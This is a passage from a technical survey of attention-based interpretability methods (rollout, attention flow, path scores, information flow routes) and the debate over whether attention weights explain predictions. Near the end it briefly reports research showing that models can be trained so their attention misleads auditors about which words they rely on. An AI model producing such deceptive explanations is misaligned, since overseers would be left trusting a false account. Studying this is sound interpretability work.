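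Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could flow from the input token to the receiver. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. The three toy paths share no edges, so their capacities add up to 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.75. In larger graphs, paths share edges, and a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best way to divide the capacity among them. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

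A third approach scores only the best path. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which an edge of weight $w$ has resistance $1/w$. Resistances add along a path, and a token's score is 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any path to the answer position $t$. An algorithm finds all the scores in one backward sweep. It sets $B_L(t) = 0$ and $B_L(i) = \infty$ for every other token, then works down through the layers:

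$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{W^{(\ell)}_{ij}} + B_\ell(i)\right], \qquad \mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{B_0(s)}$$

Token 1's best path stays and then jumps, with a resistance of 1 + 1/0.35 = 3.86 and a score of 0.26. A close relative, the widest path, keeps only the weakest edge of the best path. For token 3 as receiver, the scores are:

| Source | Rollout | Flow | Least resistance | Widest path |
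|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Token 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All four methods rank token 1 above token 2, although token 1 sends the smallest message and token 2 the largest. The formulas don't include value vectors, so no way of combining paths can correct this. Token 3 ranks first under the single-path scores and second under the two that add up paths.

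### When rollout would be exact

Rollout has a precise meaning in a very simple model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, consider a transformer with one head per layer and nothing else, not even a residual stream. After $L$ layers,

$$x_i^{(L)} = \sum_j \big(A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(1)}\big)_{ij}\; W_V^{(L)} \cdots W_V^{(1)}\, x_j^{(0)}$$

Every input vector passes through the same value matrices, so the product of the attention matrices gives the exact proportions in which the inputs mix.

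This no longer holds once we add a residual stream. A path that stays in place at some layer skips that layer's value matrix, so token 1's vector arrives in several versions, each transformed differently, and a single number isn't enough to weight them all. Rollout becomes exact again if every head's transformation $W_O W_V$ is the identity and the model has no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. In the toy case, the final states would then be $(I + A)^2 x^{(0)} = 4W^2 x^{(0)}$, and token 3's would be $4(0.58x_1 + 0.06x_2 + 0.36x_3)$.

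Even in that model, rollout would give the effect of changing a token only if the attention weights stayed fixed, but changing a token can change those weights in later layers. Real models violate all of these assumptions, and the half-and-half split was a poor guess for BERT. Finding out whether rollout tracks influence at all therefore requires experiments.

### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. The model was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the final layer's raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

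The raw weights of the first layer alone reached 0.69, so in this model, tracing attention back through the layers mostly recovered what the first layer already showed. For a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews, raw attention, rollout and flow all had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14 with the input gradients.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, compared the methods on five text-classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. Compared with raw attention, rollout did worse on four of the five datasets and flow did better on four.

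They also pointed out that if all input tokens send flow at the same time, the maximum total is unique but each token's share may not be. In the toy case, the maximum total into token 3 is 1, and tokens 1, 2 and 3 could supply 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60 of it, or 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Scoring each token in a separate calculation, as in the table above, avoids this problem. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead add a penalty that grows as an edge gets close to empty or full, which leaves a single solution.

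They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total fairly among contributors. But they define the worth of a set of tokens as the sum of their flows, so each token's Shapley value is just its own flow. The proof therefore tells us little about the model.

Their best variant also changes the capacities. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. On IMDB film reviews, masking the highest-scoring words lowered the predicted probability by 0.498 on average, compared with 0.313 for plain flow and 0.354 for rollout. Gradients without the attention weights gave 0.491, so almost all of the gain there came from the gradients. Unlike attention weights, the gradients depend on the class being predicted. The optimisation slows down as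 texts get longer, and the method covers only encoders, which are transformers without a causal mask.

### Why adding up paths favours early tokens

Language models are usually decoders, which have a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased toward the first tokens in such models, and recommended correcting for position before using either method. The bias arises because more paths lead back to earlier tokens.

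Under a causal mask, a path from token $s$ to token $t$ can stay in place or move forward at each layer, but never backward. It has to divide the $t-s$ positions among $L$ layers, and the number of ways to do this is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

The toy case has three paths from token 1, two from token 2 and one from token 3. A model with 28 layers has 28 paths from the token just before the receiver and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

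Jin and colleagues calculated each score for a network of $L \geq 2$ layers in which every edge has the same weight $c$. Rollout is $c^L N(s,t)$, where $N(s,t)$ is the number of paths between the two tokens, and it grows roughly as the distance to the power $L-1$. Flow is $c(t-s+1)$, which grows in proportion to distance. The least-resistance score is $c/L$ for every token. So rollout and flow rank the tokens from earliest to latest even when the edges carry no information about content.

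One could correct flow by dividing it by $t-s+1$, which would change the toy scores from 0.75, 0.10 and 0.60 to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.60. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) proposes a similar normalisation for decoders, so that the score doesn't depend on absolute position.

#### Collapse onto the first token

The bias persists in a real model, where edges differ in strength and the weights into each token must sum to 1. Wu and colleagues proved that in a causal model with attention only, the first token's share of every token's context approaches 1 exponentially as layers are added, if the weight matrices stay bounded. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a path traced backward from any token always has some chance of reaching token 1, and it then stays there because token 1 attends only to itself. In the toy case without a residual stream, token 1's share of token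 3 is 0.7 after one layer, 0.92 after two and 0.995 after four. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

With half of the weight on the residual stream, the collapse takes longer. After ten layers, the toy rollout matrix is approximately

$$W^{10} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.994 & 0.006 & 0 \\ 0.989 & 0.005 & 0.006 \end{pmatrix}$$

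The three rows are now almost the same, so rollout gives nearly the same explanation for every receiver.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, explain this with a standard result about products of matrices whose rows sum to 1. They measure how much the rows $p_i$ of a matrix $P$ differ with the Dobrushin coefficient,

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k} \lVert p_i - p_k \rVert_1$$

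which is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have no overlap. For a rollout matrix $R$ it satisfies

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \kappa(A^{(\ell)})}{2}$$

Every factor is below 1, because softmax weights without a mask are all positive. If the factors stay clearly below 1, the rows converge to a common row as layers are added. In the toy case, the coefficient is 0.65 after one layer, 0.42 after two and 0.011 after ten. This result doesn't determine the common row. In a causal model, though, the first row is always [1, 0, 0, ...], so if the rows converge to a common row, it must have all its weight on the first token.

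Biccari and colleagues measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement and no causal mask. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. A deep model's rollout matrix can therefore lose nearly all information about the receiver even when the model predicts about as well as a shallower one.

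They also compared the common rows of trained and untrained models. The sum of absolute differences from a uniform row was between 0.13 and 0.16 in trained models and 0.018 in untrained ones, so training changed which measurements received most of the rollout. The comparison didn't cover the coefficient, so it doesn't show whether training makes the rows converge faster.

This convergence probably comes mostly from the half-and-half rule rather than from training. If attention were perfectly uniform, the coefficient would be exactly $2^{-L}$, or about 0.00000095 for 20 layers, which is close to the measured value. The trained profile also doesn't seem to identify the measurements that matter. Rollout shared some of its top six measurements with a gradient-based method, but the two methods' rankings of all 72 measurements had a correlation close to zero.

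#### How much of the bias is real

Language models have position biases of their own. They often use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) made the path-counting argument for decoders in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They also gave Gemini 1.5 a long string of ones with a single zero at one end. The model copied the zero much more reliably from the start than from the end, where it began to fail at about 300 elements. This fits the idea that early tokens have more paths to the answer, though one such test can't rule out other causes.

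Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how much position bias exists before training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token spreads its attention roughly evenly over all earlier ones. Without a residual stream, the influence of a token at fraction $x$ of the text, after $H$ layers, is then

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

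With two layers, this density is 4.6 at the 1% mark and 0.7 halfway through the text. A residual stream adds a spike of weight $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token, where $\alpha$ is the attention branch's share. Chowdhury measured gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted U-shape. Removing the model's position encoding hardly changed the profile. The pretrained version had the same broad U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

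The spike depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers, its weight is about 0.00000006 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.29 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The half-and-half split therefore removes almost all of the last token's direct influence on itself, and deep rollout loses the right-hand side of the U.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half with a share measured at each layer:

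$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\lVert X^{(\ell)} \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn}(X^{(\ell-1)}) \rVert - \lVert X^{(\ell-1)} \rVert}{2\lVert X^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

Here $X^{(\ell-1)}$ holds all the token vectors before attention and $X^{(\ell)}$ those after attention has added its output. The resulting profiles were compared with gradients in ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, over 30 combinations of model and dataset. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move for the two profiles to match. It was 0.62 for rollout without a residual stream, 0.60 with the usual half and 0.09 with the measured shares, so the usual correction for the residual stream is barely better than none in deep decoders.

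They also proved that whether rollout collapses onto the first token depends on the sum of the shares $\lambda_\ell$ over all layers. Later tokens keep some weight if the sum stays finite as depth grows, but rollout still collapses eventually if the sum grows without limit, as it does for any fixed share.

This success concerns averages over many texts, so the rollout shows where in a text influence usually comes from, not which word mattered in a particular prompt. For models with one type of position encoding (ALiBi), Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and still predicted the profile well. For the other models, they needed message vectors as well as attention weights.

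### Testing the scores on single prompts

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on that second problem. They used Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Most of their prompts were synthetic lookup tasks. A prompt might contain filler text and records such as "river: M", then ask for the value of one key. In the two-hop version, the key leads to an intermediate word, which leads to the answer. In another version, a key has two conflicting values and the model must give the first. The remaining prompts used Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset and asked questions about them that had one-word answers.

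For each prompt, they chose 12 words and replaced them one at a time with random words of the same kind. They recorded how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the answer, repeated this with a different random word, and averaged the two absolute changes. They fixed the code, the sample sizes and the criterion for success before computing any labels for the 576 held-out prompts. The average rank correlations with the replacement effects were:

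| Task | Prompts | Least resistance | Distance | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The distance score ranks words by how close they are to the answer position. It does well on two-hop lookups because those prompts had the relevant records just before the question. Across the nine combinations of model and prompt type, the least-resistance score had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37. The replacement effects are noisy, so no score could reach 1. The effects of two different replacements of the same word had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, while the least-resistance score had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63 with the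 effect of a single replacement.

Flow did badly because it favoured early tokens, as path counting suggests. In the Qwen3 models, it ranked the 12 words from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. The flow from a token can't exceed the total capacity of the final layer's edges into the answer position from that token and the ones after it. This limit can only shrink as the source moves toward the answer, and in one of the models the flow equalled it. Rollout also strongly favoured early tokens in every dataset.

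The advantage over rollout seems to come mostly from ignoring the many weak paths, and only a small part from finding the best route. The widest path tied with the least-resistance path in four of the nine datasets and was slightly worse in the rest. An even simpler score, the largest attention weight that the answer position gives a word at any layer, was worse by only 0.03 to 0.20. For the word that contains the answer, the best path was a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts.

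Much of the correlation also comes from locating the relevant record. In the synthetic prompts, a score that only marked the words in that record would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than that of the least-resistance score. Among the other words, whose effects were small and noisy, the least-resistance score still had correlations of 0.19 to 0.33.

More surprisingly, including the lengths of the value vectors didn't help. The correlations were about the same on synthetic prompts and slightly lower on Wikipedia questions. These lengths clearly matter when attention sinks are involved, but the 12 scored tokens were ordinary words. In BERT, the transformed values of ordinary words varied only modestly in length, so the attention weights alone may have ranked these words reasonably well.

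It is not clear why the best single path works so well. If attention were fixed and the model met rollout's other assumptions, the sum over all paths would be the correct measure of influence. Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels through a few dedicated heads, while many weak paths add up to a position effect. Averaging over heads could also contribute, because it mixes a strong edge in one head with irrelevant edges in the others.

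The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. The researchers also chose words from the relevant records more often than random selection would have, and kept only Wikipedia questions that the model answered correctly. They tested rollout and flow in their standard forms, without a correction for position or a measured residual share, so a better version of either might narrow the gap.

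The best path also suggests where the model retrieves the answer. In the synthetic tasks, 87% of the jumps in the Qwen3 models occurred at one layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues didn't test this by changing anything at that layer, and replacing input words can't show where the information moved.

### Extracting the important routes

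Some methods return a route or a small graph as their main result. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start from the last token's final state and work backward. They split each state they reach into the parts that formed it: the message from each token in each head, the feed-forward output, and the previous residual stream vector. They keep only the parts whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 4%, and repeat the process for the states these parts came from.

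The method measures importance with ALTI's closeness score, so it accounts for message vectors but can miss messages that oppose the output. In the toy case with token 2's message reversed, the algorithm would remove the edge carrying that message at any threshold, along with any earlier information that reached token 3 only through that edge.

Ferrando and Voita tried the method with GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". Other researchers had already used activation patching to identify the heads involved. This technique replaces an activation with one from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. The information flow routes consisted largely of those heads, but also included more general ones, such as heads that attend to the previous token. The general heads disappeared when Ferrando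 and Voita subtracted the results for a prompt with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated form of patching.

*The Same But Different* (2024), which applies both methods to multilingual models, likewise reports that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more generic components than patching does. These larger circuits may fairly describe what the model uses, since patching finds only what differs between two prompts and its results depend on the prompt chosen for comparison. But patching provides independent evidence only for the heads that both methods find. For heads found only by information flow routes, high importance shows that a message was close to the resulting vector, but not that the prediction needed it.

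Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, apply a related idea to long chains of reasoning. They average attention over layers and heads to get one graph of tokens, then remove influence that never reaches the answer. With $a_{ki}$ as the average attention that token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$, they define the total influence of token $i$ on the answer as

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} a_{ki}\, h(k)$$

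and give the edge from $i$ to $k$ the share $a_{ki}h(k)/h(i)$. Suppose token 3 is the answer in the toy case, so $h(3) = 1$. Then $h(2) = 0.1$ and $h(1) = 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.78$. About 90% of token 1's influence on the answer goes directly to token 3 and 10% goes through token 2, even though token 2 gives token 1 more of its attention than token 3 does.

To test these scores, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked those with the lowest flow. Because the test changes the running model, it is evidence that the high-flow tokens affect the answer. But many of those tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, and the experiment didn't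 compare flow with a simpler score such as the total attention a token receives. So it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on tracing paths.

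## The argument that attention weights do not explain predictions

In the tests so far, scores built from attention weights sometimes predicted the effect of changing a word fairly well and sometimes hardly at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave a general argument against relying on the weights. They objected to the common practice of highlighting the words with the highest weights and presenting them as the reason for a model's output. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

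1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If they faithfully explain it, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In trained models, the weights often fail both conditions.
4. So attention weights don't faithfully explain predictions.

An explanation is "faithful" here if it matches what produced the output. If attention weights failed either condition, that would be enough to conclude that they do not explain predictions, so the debate has mostly been about whether the conditions are fair and whether the experiments test them.

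The models were not transformers. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier uses only the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no task, the predicted probability is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

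where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For comparison, they also trained models with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately, so that no hidden state contains information about any other word.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two standard measures of importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change to a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is missing. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two thirds of pairs. The table gives average correlations with the attention weights, with a range where the two classes differed:

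| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

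Across all tasks, the correlations with gradients were 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder.

Jain and Wallace conceded that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a true measure of which words matter. They also conceded that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Even their main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), found this part convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

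The averaging encoder helps to locate the problem. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so for a word with input $x_t$ the gradient is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\alpha_t\; \theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}}_{\text{averaging encoder}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{u} \alpha_u\; \theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_t}}_{\text{BiLSTM}}$$

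With the averaging encoder, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so a good correlation between the two is partly built in. This doesn't fully explain the averaging encoder's higher correlation, because it was also higher by about 0.375 with leave-one-out, which has no such built-in link. With the BiLSTM, a word can affect the output through every hidden state, so a word with a low weight at its own position can still have an effect through positions with high weights. The low correlations therefore mainly show that a weight on a hidden state is not a weight on the word at the same position.

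#### Erasing weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights at least rank hidden states correctly by their importance to the prediction. The test set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classifier. In recurrent models that attend to sentences, erasing either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one left the predicted class unchanged in 84% to 90% of documents. In 8% to 12%, only erasing the highest-weighted sentence changed the class, and in about 1% to 3%, only erasing the random sentence did.

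So the top weight mattered more than a random one, but usually neither mattered enough to change the decision. This is weaker evidence against attention weights as explanations than it looks, because if several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it, so no single sentence is necessary.

Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights from the top of a ranking downward until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures to change it. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the number of documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking needed fewer. In models without an encoder, where each hidden state depends on one word, the attention ranking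 did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found somewhat more support for using attention weights as explanations. They ranked hidden states by attention weight and measured how much information the states at each rank carried about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which scores each hidden state with a small neural network, states with higher weights tended to be more informative, though not when the weights were close together. Weights from scaled dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, were a less reliable indicator of which states were informative. The method pools each rank over the whole test set, so it can't show which state mattered for a single prediction.

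### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review that complains of "a waste of time". Their model placed much of its attention weight on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same probability. In their view, the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

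They produced such alternatives in two ways. First, they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for this review. Second, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts had alternatives close to that maximum. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving the weights changed the prediction a lot.

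The adversarial search was bound to succeed to some extent because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out, a binary classifier reduces the text to a single number. In the formula above, new weights only have to meet two conditions to keep the prediction the same: they must sum to 1 and give the same total $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. There is one weight per word, so the average IMDb review, with 179 words, leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can shift. The toy head with one-number values had the same freedom on a smaller scale.

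Random shuffling is harder to dismiss because it doesn't search for a combination that happens to balance. If most shuffles leave the output alone, most of the hidden states must have similar scores $s_t$. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a total of about −4.6, so if every hidden state in the review scores −4.6, any weights give 0.01. The BiLSTM would have spread the verdict across the text before attention. That would also explain the alternative weights, because the hidden state at "was" could contain the information that the review is negative, even though the word itself doesn't.

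Wiegreffe and Pinter tested how much these models depended on attention by making all the attention weights equal. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions, since attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. On the diabetes task, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed there.

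#### Could a model learn the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. A trained model computes these weights from its hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Substituting different weights separately for each text does not show that any model would produce them.

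They therefore trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. For each text, it minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{old}})$$

where TVD is the difference between the predicted probabilities, KL is a measure of how much the attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. The results were mixed:

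| Task | F1, ordinary model | F1, equal weights | F1, adversarial model | Divergence of its weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Models with quite different attention weights can therefore learn to predict equally well, although for most tasks the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Some of the difference would occur anyway, since the ordinary model's weights for patients without diabetes already varied widely when Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained it from different random starting points.

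They also tested whether the weights identify useful words. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and varied the weights it used to combine the words. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights, which were further from the original than those in the table. The ordinary weights clearly mark words that are informative about the label. But a word can be informative for a second network even if the first network didn't use it, so this is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

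#### Must an explanation be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people use attention as *an* explanation of a prediction, not the only one, and that finding another doesn't make it false. This seems right when a text contains several sufficient reasons. Jain and Wallace had already argued that a model should highlight all of them in that case, though they accepted that others might consider one enough. However, a very different pattern of attention that gives the same prediction is a counterexample to the claim that the original pattern was needed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter saw value in the test for that purpose.

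In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher tried to restore uniqueness with "efficient" attention, their version of effective attention in which the weights sum to 1. Any two sets of weights that produce the same head output reduce to the same efficient weights, and replacing the original weights with these leaves the prediction unchanged.

This doesn't answer the objection completely. Efficient weights depend only on the head's output and the value vectors, so they contain no further information about how the head arrived at that output. They are unique for an output vector, but a binary classifier reduces that vector to one number, so different efficient weights can still give the same prediction. Naim and Asher's proof that efficient weights are never negative is mistaken. If three tokens have values 1, 0 and −1 and weights 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the efficient weights are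 about 0.77, 0.33 and −0.11.

Their experiments used models with a single attention layer. To show that different efficient weights change predictions, they replaced each weight with 1 minus that weight. For a text of 179 words, the new weights sum to 178, but softmax weights always sum to 1, so we can learn little from the changed predictions.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A heat map that highlights "waste" is plausible because a person would point to the same word, but that agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. If a model relied on something foolish, a faithful explanation of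 its prediction might convince nobody.

Jain and Wallace's results affect work that uses attention to audit a model, though Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that they don't affect work that uses it to provide plausible reasons. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that training can make a model's attention misleading about which words it relies on, with little loss of accuracy. An auditor who had only the attention weights of such a model would have a plausible but false explanation, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case.

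Five years after the first papers, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and every test relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

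### From one attention layer to a deep transformer

The assumption behind heat maps carried over from recurrent networks to transformers. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), the prevailing hypothesis about transformers is that if token $i$ gives token $j$ a high weight, then $j$ has a meaningful influence on $i$. How much of the 2019 argument applies to transformers?

The objection that hidden states mix information from different words is stronger in transformers, because the mixing happens again at every layer, as Brunner and colleagues' measurements in BERT showed. When a text is long, many different sets of attention weights can still produce the same head output.

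The finding that attention was nearly dispensable in a BiLSTM doesn't apply to transformers. A BiLSTM moves information between words without attention, so its attention layer could be close to redundant. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention. Equal weights in every head would still move some information, but only as an average over all visible tokens. Dong and colleagues' blocking experiment showed how much Qwen3-4B-Base depended on attention to particular tokens.

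The adversarial experiments don't transfer directly to transformers either. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed while they changed the attention weights, which makes sense for a single attention layer just before the output. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes those in later layers.

Changing the attention weights without changing the output is also harder in Llama 3.2 than in a binary classifier. The classifier outputs one number, whereas Llama 3.2 scores about 128,000 vocabulary entries from a final hidden state of a few thousand numbers. New attention weights in the last layer could probably match all of those scores only by producing almost the same final hidden state. Matching only the most likely next token would be far easier, so how much the weights can change depends on what counts as the same prediction.

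### Tests on language models

A simple test of attention weights is whether they differ when a model's behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Under the conditions where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages over heads and layers cannot explain why the model disobeyed, though they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

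#### The result depends on the test

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran a broader evaluation on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the original prediction survived:

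$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a film review has a score of 0.78 and an empty input has 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so 79% of the signal survives. With replacement tokens in the gaps, the score is 0.61 and only 39% survives.

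Almost any damage to a text lowers the score, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the procedure with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets for which the score fell less than it did for the high-attention tokens. Chance would give 50%, and they count 55% or more as positive evidence of faithfulness.

With deletion, attention's win rate was above 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and English task. It ranged from 44.0% for GPT-2 to 94.9% for Qwen 2.5, both on IMDb reviews. Switching to replacement moved five of the 28 results across the 55% line. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while Qwen's barely changed on the same task (77.3% and 77.5%). Replacement can also raise the win rate, as it did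 for Llama 3.2 on IMDb reviews (from 71.3% to 91.8%), perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a very strange text.

These results also matter for the argument that attention should agree with gradients. In the same deletion tests, gradients did better than chance in only 14 of 28 combinations, and they often assigned the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence. At least in these models, attention and gradients could disagree in some cases because gradients measure importance poorly.

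Basu and Chakraborty also compared the highlighted tokens with those that people had marked as reasons. In three models on e-SNLI, agreement with people, a measure of plausibility, had almost no correlation with the win rate, a measure of faithfulness (absolute value below 0.04). About 400 examples per model are too few to rule out a weak link.

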